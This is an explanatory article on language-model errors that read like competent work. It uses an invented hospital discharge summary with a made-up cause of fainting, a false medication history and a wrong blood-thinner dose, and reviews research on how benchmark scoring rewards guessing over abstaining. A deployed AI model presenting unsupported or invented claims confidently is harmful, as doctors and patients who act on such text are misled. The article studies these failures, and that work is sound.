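# Plausible but wrong: language-model errors that are hard to see in medicine, law and other high-stakes work

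## Three kinds of error that read like good answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes produce false answers that look like competent work, with the right vocabulary, a sensible order and a confident tone. False or unsupported output that a model presents as fact is usually called *hallucination*. Obvious hallucinations are easy to catch, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* pointed out, and the convincing ones are the real problem. They matter most when somebody acts on the text, as a doctor acts on a discharge summary or a lawyer on a memo about case law.

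Three kinds of error are especially likely to survive a careful reading. An *unsupported explanation* is a reason, finding or cause that a model states confidently without evidence. A *coherent false account* is a false story, document or chain of reasoning whose parts agree with one another. A *typical-case answer* is a figure or judgment that fits the average or most common case but is given for a different one.

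### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a language model in two stages, and both leave room for plausible errors. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The text isn't labelled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model to answer usefully. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a common method in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model further to favour the kind they prefer.

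The *prompt* is the text the model receives, including standing instructions and any case details or documents. The model continues this text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes a list of likely continuations, picks one of the leading candidates and adds it to the text. Many models also produce *written reasoning* (or chain of thought), a step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. Many systems add *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents and puts them into the prompt for the model to answer from. The basic procedure has no step that checks a sentence against the facts. Retrieval and written reasoning can add one, but how well they do so has to be tested.

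A model can also decline to answer or report that the evidence is missing, which is called *abstention*. A score that ignores abstentions can mislead. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its model o4-mini gave 24% right answers, 75% wrong ones and 1% abstentions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% abstentions. Counting only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong ones. A *false abstention* occurs when a model declines to answer even though the question had an answer and the evidence was available. To test whether a model abstains when it should, researchers often put a *planted falsehood* (an invented test, drug, case or fact) into a question and see whether the model accepts it.

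*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, write the condition as Pr(C = 1 | S = t) = t for every t between 0 and 1, where S is the model's confidence and C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A calibrated model still makes mistakes at the rate its confidence predicts, and its calibration may not help the reader. DeVilling imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions at 70% confidence and gets exactly 35 right, which is perfect calibration. Every answer takes the form "The answer is X", so the wording doesn't show which 15 are wrong.

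### An invented hospital case

The following case is invented. A 76-year-old woman goes into hospital on a Monday with a blood clot in her leg. She goes home on Thursday, and a language model drafts the discharge summary from the ward notes. Her family doctor receives the summary but not the notes.

| Ward notes | Model's summary |
|---|---|
| She fainted on Tuesday. Nobody measured her blood pressure standing up or recorded her heart rhythm. | She fainted because her blood pressure fell when she stood up. |
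| A doctor prescribed a new blood-pressure tablet on Monday. The pharmacist withheld it and she never took it. | She began the tablet on Monday, fainted on Tuesday, stopped the tablet on Wednesday and has not fainted since. |
| Weight 60 kg. Creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, 22 ml per minute (severely reduced). | Continue enoxaparin, 60 mg by injection twice a day. |
| She told a nurse that she would accept a higher risk of dying to avoid another hospital stay. | Readmit her at once if she faints again. |

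The stated cause of the faint is an unsupported explanation. A doctor who reads it will ask whether a fall in blood pressure on standing could cause a faint, and in old age it commonly does. But the explanation has no measurement to support it, and that omission is hard to notice in a well-written sentence. The explanation may even be true. It does harm by making the question seem settled, so that nobody looks for a heart rhythm disorder.

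The story of the tablet is false, but its parts agree, which is what a reader would naturally check. The dates run in order, the drug could cause the faint, and the faints end when the patient stops taking it. Such agreement is good evidence when it comes from witnesses who haven't spoken to each other. Here a single process wrote each part as a continuation of the parts before it, so their agreement adds very little. A mock school essay in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* shows how far such a chain can run. In it, Thomas Edison invents the cotton gin in 1910, the machine makes gin out of cotton, cheap gin leads to drunkenness, and drunkenness leads to Prohibition. Each step follows from the last, but most readers know enough history to see that the story is nonsense. The family doctor doesn't know what happened on the ward, so can't recognize the tablet story as false in the same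 way.

The dose is right for a typical patient but wrong for this one, and looking up the standard dose makes the error harder to catch. Enoxaparin is a blood thinner that leaves the body largely through the kidneys. The standard treatment dose is 1 mg per kilogram twice a day, so a doctor who looks it up will find that 60 mg is correct for a woman of 60 kg. But her creatinine clearance is below 30 ml per minute, and at that level the US label cuts the frequency to once a day. She would get double the recommended daily amount, with a risk of bleeding. The advice to readmit her is hard to recognise as an error for a similar reason, because most doctors would give it and most patients would want it.

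Style gives little help either. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined 3,019 high-confidence short answers, 2,161 of them wrong, from a small model that runs on the user's own device. It compared 15 features that a user can see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, and found that the wrong answers did not look different from the right ones. Larger models and longer documents may behave differently. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) includes a false explanation of GROUP BY, a database command, that keeps the sentence pattern of the correct explanation and changes only what the command does. The example is from a set of 212 pairs of answers built by one non-expert, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. Experiments on readers are needed to find out whether trained readers notice these errors in practice.

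### Two senses of "averaged values"

The dose and the readmission advice are both typical-case answers, but "value" means something different in each. A dose is a quantity, like a risk or a threshold for treatment. Suppose an operation kills 1% of fit patients and 11% of patients with heart failure, and one patient in ten has heart failure. The average risk is 2%. That figure is correct for the population as a whole, but it is double the risk for a fit patient and less than a fifth of the risk for a patient with heart failure.

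The readmission advice rests on a value judgment about which trade-offs are worth making. Models tend towards the common view on values too. Hu and colleagues cite work in which models answered nuanced survey questions on politics and morality with almost no variation, as if everyone agreed. They also cite a finding that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, made models better at predicting the consensus and worse at representing disagreement. Models can also default to what seems typical of a group rather than of the whole population. When a user who asked for college recommendations had implicitly revealed that they were Black, models disproportionately suggested historically Black colleges, which replaces the individual with a stereotype.

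The two senses call for different checks. Her kidney result settles the dose. However much data there is about other patients, the only way to find out what she would give up to stay at home is to ask her or read what she told the nurse.

### Existing classifications

The oldest common scheme sorts errors by what they contradict. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls an error *intrinsic* if it contradicts the prompt and *extrinsic* if it conflicts with the training data or with reality. If a model is given an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and it writes in its summary that the regulator rejected the vaccine, the error is intrinsic. Two related terms are *faithfulness*, which is whether the output sticks to the input, and *factuality*, which is whether the output is correct.

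The tablet story is an intrinsic error if the prompt included the drug chart. If the hospital had supplied only the doctors' notes, the same sentence would be extrinsic, so the label depends on the documents supplied as much as on the error. The cause given for the faint contradicts nothing, so it fits the scheme only under an older definition, in which extrinsic errors add information that nobody can verify from the source. The dose fits the scheme worst. The notes don't state the correct dose, and 60 mg twice a day is right for most people of her weight. The error is visible only when someone combines her kidney result with the prescribing rule.

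Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured*, sort a model's errors by whether it can answer correctly when asked in another way. They take a question with a known answer and repeat it with different wording, instructions and settings for choosing the next word, adding no hints. If the model answers any version correctly, the original error is a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a trick question in psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people reply "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If the model answers every version incorrectly and never expresses doubt, the error is a *confabulation*. If it gets every version wrong but admits uncertainty in at least one, the case counts as *expressed uncertainty*, not hallucination.

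Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions. Of the errors, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to admit ignorance, confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%, but semantic illusions stayed about the same, at 64%.

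These figures offer less hope than they seem to that better prompts will solve the problem. An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under even one rewording. The typical semantic illusion was answered correctly under about one paraphrase in six for Gemma and one in eight for Llama, and a user who does not know the answer cannot tell which paraphrase worked. The category of expressed uncertainty also includes questions that the model first answered wrongly with full confidence, if it admitted doubt under another wording, which does not help a user who saw only the first answer.

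The rewording test is also hard to apply to the hospital case. It requires a known right answer, but nobody knows why the woman fainted, so the best response is to abstain. For the dose, the obvious rewording is to add "adjust for her kidney function". But that is a hint, which isn't allowed in the test, and a doctor who thinks of adding it has already noticed the danger.

Hu and colleagues propose a broader scheme in which many failures are forms of *miscalibration*, a mismatch between what a model produces or how confident it is and what it should match. They distinguish four types:

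- *Probabilistic*: the outputs do not follow a distribution that the prompt specifies. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, one model put over 60% of its probability on 5.
- *Semantic*: confidence in a claim does not reflect whether the claim is correct.
- *Distributional*: the outputs cover too little of the range of valid answers.
- *Metacognitive*: the model misjudges its own competence, and so answers when it should ask, search or abstain.

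The hospital summary contains no example of probabilistic miscalibration. The tablet story is semantic miscalibration, since the model states a falsehood without hedging. The cause given for the faint resembles premature closure, an example Hu and colleagues discuss in which a model commits to a diagnosis on too little evidence. They separate high confidence in a wrong diagnosis, which is semantic miscalibration, from failure to recognise that it would be better to ask a question or abstain, which is a metacognitive fault. The two can occur separately, since a model may answer despite low confidence if its training favours responsiveness. To distinguish them, Hu and colleagues suggest using pairs of cases, one answerable and one with too little information, and recording both the model's confidence and its decision to answer, ask or abstain.

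Answers that fit the typical case are harder to classify. Averaged value judgments belong under distributional miscalibration, because several answers are valid and the model keeps giving the most common one. But a dose for a particular patient has a narrow correct range, and a calibration check can miss the error entirely. Suppose a model recommends the standard dose to 100 patients with 90% confidence, and 90 of them have healthy kidneys. Ninety answers are right, so calibration is perfect, but the model is wrong about all ten patients whose kidneys are failing. Only a separate check of those ten patients would reveal the error.

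Hu and colleagues argue that their four types of error all involve a model's inability to represent uncertainty accurately. They answer the objection that these are separate problems with separate fixes, such as retrieval for false facts and more random sampling for lack of variety, by calling such fixes patches. But they describe their framework as diagnostic, not causal, and a shared description does not establish a shared cause. The standard dose, for example, could come from a model that represents its uncertainty well on average but failed to connect two lines of the notes.

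### Overlaps and omissions

The three kinds of error often occur together. In the hospital summary, the tablet story supplies a reason for the unsupported cause, and each makes the other easier to believe. DeVilling gives a smaller example, in which a model with no access to shipping records is asked when a package will arrive and replies that it should take three to five business days. This figure is typical, but the model has no evidence that it applies to this package. Each kind of error requires a different check. Searching for the evidence would expose an unsupported explanation, comparing the account with an independent record would expose a coherent false one, and looking at what is unusual about the case would expose a typical-case answer.

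Many errors fall outside these three kinds. Omissions are probably the most important of them in medicine. Axios reports a Yale study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out details such as how long symptoms had lasted. Other examples are false abstention and wrong facts that nothing else depends on, such as the three different wrong birthdays that a chatbot gave for one of OpenAI's researchers.

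### The dispute over names

*AI Hallucinations* (2024) collected definitions of "hallucination" from many fields, and they conflict. Some define it as output that is incorrect or nonsensical, some as output that is absent from the training data, and some as false content that would convince a non-expert. The hospital summary contains nothing nonsensical, so a doctor who took the word in its everyday sense might look for the wrong kind of error.

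Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) argues that the word does not imply that a model perceives anything, carries less stigma for people with mental illness, and does not suggest malice. It is still a term for a human disorder applied to software. Kim and colleagues have since given it a second, narrower technical meaning, an error that no rewording fixes.

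The case for the word "bullshit" draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for truth. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that "hallucination" misleads the public about how the technology works, encourages people to treat software as a mind, and may shift blame from the people who build and use the technology. On this view, a chatbot bullshits even when its output is true. The word therefore suits unsupported explanations, which are sometimes true by luck, but it cannot be used to separate good answers from bad ones. Routledge's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* objects to blanket moral judgments and asks for concepts aimed at specific types of faulty output.

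*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares a model to a student who fills in every blank because wrong answers aren't penalized. Whether the errors are called "guesses" or "bullshit" affects which remedies seem likely to work. A model that guesses may have information about which of its answers are guesses, and training or prompting might bring that out. "Bullshit" implies that nothing in the process tracks truth, so someone or something outside the model has to check the answers.

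The lack of an agreed definition also affects measurement. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four had done so in their own work. A published hallucination rate may therefore include answers in which the model expressed uncertainty.

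## Theory: why training produces plausible errors

Some of these errors are falsehoods that models repeat from their training text. But a model would still make mistakes if every sentence in that text were true, and there are mathematical arguments for which mistakes to expect.

### Writing valid text and recognising it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared writing valid text with judging whether text is valid. They proved that a model that imitates its training text well and rarely writes errors would also be good at judging validity. So if the training text gives no way to judge whether a statement is true, a model that imitates that text well must write errors.

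The plausible texts of some kind, such as all statements that give a named person a birthday, consist of a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each set. "I don't know" counts as valid. All the training text comes from V, so it contains no errors. After pretraining, the model gives every text a probability, which is how often it would write that text.

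These probabilities can double as a judge. Call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Then imagine testing the judge on a mixture, half of it sampled from the training text and half picked at random from the errors. Kalai and colleagues' theorem is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- *err* is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- *err_iiv* is the share of the test mixture that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Coin-flipping would give 0.5.
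- *|V|/|E|* is the number of valid texts for each erroneous one. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- *δ* measures how far the model departs from its training text. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training text.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which gives the factor of 2. When the judge wrongly rejects a valid text, the model has given a low probability to something that people do write. If δ is small, the model gives low-probability texts about the same total probability as the training text does. At most |V| of these texts are valid, each with a probability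 of at most 1/|E|, so their combined probability is at most |V|/|E| and errors must make up the rest of the total.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave its high-probability texts too much weight overall, training could still improve its predictions by scaling all their probabilities down by one factor. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. This form compares the model's output with its training text, whereas calibration in the usual sense compares confidence with accuracy.

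### The birthday example

For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the |V|/|E| term is about half a percent. Suppose the training text is enough to determine four fifths of the birthdays that come up and has no information about the rest. The judge then makes no errors on the four fifths and is right half the time on the rest, so err_iiv is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Doubling that and subtracting the |V|/|E| term leaves just over 19%, so with δ near zero, at least 19% of the model's birthday statements will be false.

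Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays the training text leaves out by counting those that appear in it exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a text mentions birthdays ten times, five of them Einstein's, three Marie Curie's and one each for two local councillors, then two of the ten mentions are one-offs, and the estimated chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is 20%. The model may have memorised both councillors' birthdays. Its errors fall on people who don't appear in the text at all, and the share of one-offs indicates how many such people to expect. The researchers therefore predict that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the data, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

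The minimum error rate gets closer to *sr*, the share of training examples that appear only once, as the amount of data grows. For N training examples, the full bound is err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ, which holds with at least 99% probability. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 19.3% with ten billion examples but only 7.7% with a million.

Adding honest abstentions to the training text doesn't remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated learner whose error rate is close to the minimum. It memorises every birthday in the data. For anyone else, it abstains at exactly the rate found in the training text for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. A model that imitated discharge summaries in this way would name a cause for a faint about as often as doctors do, whether or not anyone had found a cause in that patient, so some of its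 explanations would be unsupported.

The birthday result assumes that facts follow no pattern. It extends a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that did not cover prompts or abstention. Under the earlier theorem, as restated in *Innovation* (2026), a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate roughly equal to the *missing mass*, the probability of facts absent from the training text. The proof assumes that every unseen statement is about equally likely to be true. One form of the bound also becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, and Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption to remove that dependence on size.

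Causes of fainting, unlike birthdays, follow a pattern, so a model that attributes every faint in old age to a fall in blood pressure will be right far more often than one that guesses birthdays. It will be wrong about the patients who fainted for some other reason.

Some errors have nothing to do with rare facts. Models have often invented references, even though books and articles usually appear many times in training text, on publishers' pages and in other works' references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. Models can also miscount letters. OpenAI's 2025 paper, an earlier version of the same work, reports that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. The model processes chunks such as "SEE" instead of single letters, which makes counting letters hard unless it spells the word out first. A related model, DeepSeek-R1,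 did this in its written reasoning and got the answer right.

Long documents raise the error rate further because, under the theorem, a text is an error if it contains even one falsehood. If a summary makes 20 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, about 18% of summaries will contain a falsehood. In practice the statements aren't independent, because each one continues the text before it. Once a summary states that the patient started a tablet on Monday, a sentence about stopping the tablet becomes more likely. This would favour coherent false accounts over scattered mistakes, although the theorem doesn't cover whether the parts of a text agree.

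None of this gives an error rate for ChatGPT or any other finished product. Post-training can make δ so large that the bound no longer implies any errors. If 20% of facts appear once and δ is 0.3, for example, the minimum error rate is below zero. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors and have a δ close to 1. OpenAI's paper reproduces results from a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

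### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could therefore remove many of these errors by teaching models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it falls short partly because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p points for answering and zero for abstaining. Answering gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

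OpenAI's 2025 paper checked ten influential benchmarks. Nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a passable answer containing a hallucination.

A penalty for errors can make abstaining the better choice. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L. Setting L = t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, because the expected score is then positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

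For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. (The 2025 version prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip. The 2026 version has 3.)

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether ordinary scoring discourages a safer system. They gave four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In the safer version, the model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the share of questions that each version got right and wrong. The shares of wrong answers are differences between published scores, so they may be off by a point.

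| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut Gemini's wrong answers by about two thirds, but it would lower Gemini's score by ten points on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. All four models lost accuracy with the check. With one point deducted for each error, all four scored higher with the check than without it.

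The algebra shows the best strategy for a test-taker, but it can't show that benchmark scores made current models guess. Kalai and colleagues support that claim by pointing out that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by benchmark results. Their experiment shows which version of a model a developer would prefer under each scoring rule, but not how a model would turn out after training under a different rule.

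No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, either. A wrong weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym, and users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. The rule also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time will still give those answers under a 75% threshold, and 40% of them will be wrong.

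### When a detail of the case is missing

A model could have learned people's birthdays in training, but the right dose for a particular patient also depends on facts about that patient, which the prompt may leave out or the model may fail to use. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) analysed an extreme version of this problem, in which a model answers a question about an image it never received.

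Their Proposition 1 covers the case where a model has an image but doesn't use it. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the right answer. Training minimises a loss that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The two models' average losses differ by exactly I(A; V | Q), the amount of information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question alone makes the answer predictable, this difference is small, and training does little to favour the model that uses the image.

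The same calculation works for a patient's kidney function. Suppose 80% of patients need 10 mg of an invented drug, and the other 20%, whose kidneys are failing, need 4 mg. A model that ignores kidney function does worse by 0.72 bits per answer, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If only 2% of patients needed the lower dose, the difference would be 0.14 bits. Training therefore puts less pressure on a model to learn rarer exceptions, even when getting them wrong is dangerous.

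Although this loss puts only weak pressure on a model to use the image, the best model under it does use the image. Ahmed and colleagues hypothesize that real models might not because their language part has already had extensive pretraining. It therefore answers many questions well without the image and leaves little error for the image part to learn from. Some answers are predictable from the wording of the question. On 46% of the questions in their test, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, though they note that this count doesn't measure the information in the proposition.

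Proposition 2 concerns an image that is absent. The training data always include the image, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model does without one. Training leaves that behaviour open. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely for such a question:

p(answer | question, no image) = the average of p(answer | question, image) over likely images ≈ p(answer | question, most likely image)

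The model would then answer as if it had received the most likely image. It is a mathematical fact that the loss does not account for absent images, but the averaging is an assumption about how models generalise. The experiments on missing images test what models do.

### The dose example

Now suppose the model has to recommend a dose of the invented drug without the patient's kidney result. The average dose is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 mg, which is 1.2 mg too little for most patients and more than double the right dose for the rest.

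| Method | Result in 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Give everyone the average, 8.8 mg | Nobody gets the right dose |
| Give everyone the most common dose, 10 mg | 80 get the right dose, 20 get two and a half times too much |
| Pick 10 mg or 4 mg at random, with chances of 80% and 20% | About 68 get the right dose |
| Find out each patient's kidney function first | All 100 get the right dose |

A language model is unlikely to print "8.8 mg" unless someone asks it for an average. The averaging in Proposition 2 applies to the probabilities of answers, giving "10 mg" a probability of 80% and "4 mg" 20%. If the model picks the more likely answer, it will recommend 10 mg every time and be wrong for one patient in five.

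The final step of the proposition replaces the average with the single most likely case, which changes the model's confidence but not the dose it gives. A model that averages over the cases assigns 10 mg a probability of 80%, so a strict enough threshold would make it abstain. A model that answers as if the patient had healthy kidneys assigns the same dose a probability of 100% and would never abstain. The approximation is good only when one case is much more likely than all the others, and a 20% chance of another case is too large to ignore.

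The most likely answer in the training data may also not be the most likely one for a clinic's patients. Ahmed and colleagues note that people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, so an imagined scan may lean towards alarming findings. Medical writing could distort doses in the opposite direction. If patients with failing kidneys make up 20% of the clinic but only 5% of the cases in the training text, the model will assign 95% probability to the standard dose, which is right for only 80% of the clinic's patients.

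The argument about images applies to patients' notes only by analogy. Ahmed and colleagues' training data contained no questions with the image missing, whereas ordinary text contains many questions that lack a necessary detail. Some replies to those questions ask for the missing detail, and a model can learn from them. How often models do ask has to be tested. As a remedy, Ahmed and colleagues added blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the right response.

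Kalai and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover errors that depend on facts missing from the prompt, because it classes a response as valid or erroneous from the prompt and the response alone. Their 2025 OpenAI paper gives the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines, but gets an answer about mobiles. The paper leaves such "hidden context" to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover a dose that is wrong only because of a kidney result the prompt doesn't mention.

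### What a prompt can change

In the dose example, adding the kidney result to the prompt makes the right dose certain for either kind of patient.

A prompt can also change the confidence threshold for answering. If it sets the threshold at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A calibrated model that is 80% sure then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and recommends 10 mg, so one patient in five gets the wrong dose. If the prompt sets the threshold at 90%, the penalty is 9 points, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model should abstain. In 100 patients, abstaining prevents 20 wrong doses but withholds 80 right ones. The doctor still has to find out the patient's kidney function, but the missing answer is a reason to check it.

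Rewording can't do either of these things by itself. If the new prompt contains the same facts about the patient, the chance that the patient needs 10 mg is still 80%, and no method of choosing a dose from those facts will be right more often than that. "Think carefully", "act as a senior pharmacist" and "do not hallucinate" add no information about this patient's kidneys. No wording could recover a heart rhythm that nobody recorded when the woman in the hospital example fainted.

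This limit applies only to information missing from the prompt. Models often fail to use information they have, and rewording the prompt can help them use it. In the hospital example, the creatinine clearance was in the notes, so an instruction to check kidney function before giving a dose might well have produced the right dose. Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions, which disappear under some rewordings, are errors of this type. An instruction to ask for missing details can also help, but the new information then comes from the doctor's reply.

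Retrieval also adds information if it fetches the right document. A search of drug labels will find the dosing rule but not the patient's kidney result, which is in the hospital's records. When a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess, as OpenAI's paper points out.

Kalai and colleagues found that the four models they tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four would have scored higher by never answering.

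### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers make the much stronger claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proved a version of this claim with a *diagonal argument*, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

They model the world as a function that gives exactly one right output for every input, and they treat a language model as a computer program that always produces an output. They number a family of such models, at every stage of training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. They then define the truth so that the right answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question.

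A small change to the argument produces infinitely many errors for every model on the list. If the right answer to question n differs from the answers of the first n models, model 5 is wrong on question 5 and on every question after it. Xu and colleagues extend the result to any single computable model and conclude that a model can't eliminate its own hallucinations, whatever the prompt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional".

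The proof is sound, but it uses an artificial truth built to contradict the models, and nothing in the argument connects that truth to medicine or law. Xu and colleagues accept that prompting can reduce hallucination, for instance by steering a model towards an easier method of solving a problem. They claim only that it cannot eliminate errors for every possible truth. They also state that their theorem for single models doesn't apply when a system gets outside knowledge, for example from a database or search engine.

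A model can also avoid errors by abstaining. OpenAI's paper describes a system that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a database of questions with known answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but maintain that any model that answers some unfamiliar questions will be wrong in some possible world. The two positions are compatible, because OpenAI's system avoids errors by attempting very little, and it couldn't draft a discharge summary. A hospital would want to know how much useful work a model can do at an acceptable error rate, and neither argument shows this.

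Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, replied by measuring how often errors occur instead of how many inputs can cause them. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose someone picks a whole number, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on. Infinitely many numbers are larger than 20, but the chance of picking one of them is about one in a million. Likewise, a model could be wrong on infinitely many questions without its errors being pervasive, if almost nobody asks those questions.

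Suzuki and colleagues proved that, with enough correct training data, some training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. This holds for any ground truth, including the artificial ones in the diagonal argument. They conclude that practical problems with hallucination come from the data or the training method, and that the inevitability theorems don't explain them.

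Their result gives little reassurance about present products. It assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. The proof uses a program that memorises questions with their answers and returns a blank for anything else. In the worst case, the program needs enough data to cover nearly every possible question up to some length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible strings of 100 characters. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the program or claim that real models need so much data, since real language has regularities that their worst case ignores. But a patient's full record is almost never an exact copy of an earlier one, so memorising whole prompts would be useless on a ward.

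The diagonal argument doesn't explain the errors in the hospital summary. Choosing the right frequency for enoxaparin only requires comparing a creatinine clearance of 22 with a limit of 30, and leaving blank the cause of a faint requires no computation. Xu and colleagues list as a limitation that their work doesn't account for hallucinations on problems a model can solve.

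## Studies of model internals: what the model registers and what it says

A warning that the model was guessing when it named a cause for the faint would help the family doctor who reads the invented discharge summary. So would an accurate explanation of how the model arrived at that cause. Researchers have looked for both by examining the computations inside models and by testing whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers.

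### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. To build a probe for wrong answers, they ask the model questions with known answers, save the activations from one layer, and label each saved list "right" or "wrong". The probe learns a weight for each number in the list. One common type then computes

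p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. If there were only two activations, 1 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, then w·h + b would be 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the probe would estimate a 73% chance of an error. Researchers then test the probe on answers they left out of its training.

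A probe that passes this test shows a correlation between activations and errors. It doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects, or even that the probe detects error itself. If most of the wrong answers in the training set are about obscure people, a probe could succeed by detecting obscure names, and it would then miss a wrong dose of a common drug.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

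Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separated errors caused by missing knowledge from errors a model makes even though it can produce the right answer. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) each trivia question six times. They counted an answer as known if the model was right all six times and as unknown if it was wrong all six times. On TriviaQA, one of their two question sets, about two thirds of the answers were known and about 30% were unknown for each model.

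The researchers then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Some demanded accuracy, some gave the user a personality, and some described a weak student who only needed to pass a test. The models got between 3% and 14% of the known questions wrong. Demanding accuracy didn't prevent these errors. When told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Part of the effect may come from showing the models fewer examples, since the original test included three sample questions with answers and the later prompts included only one.

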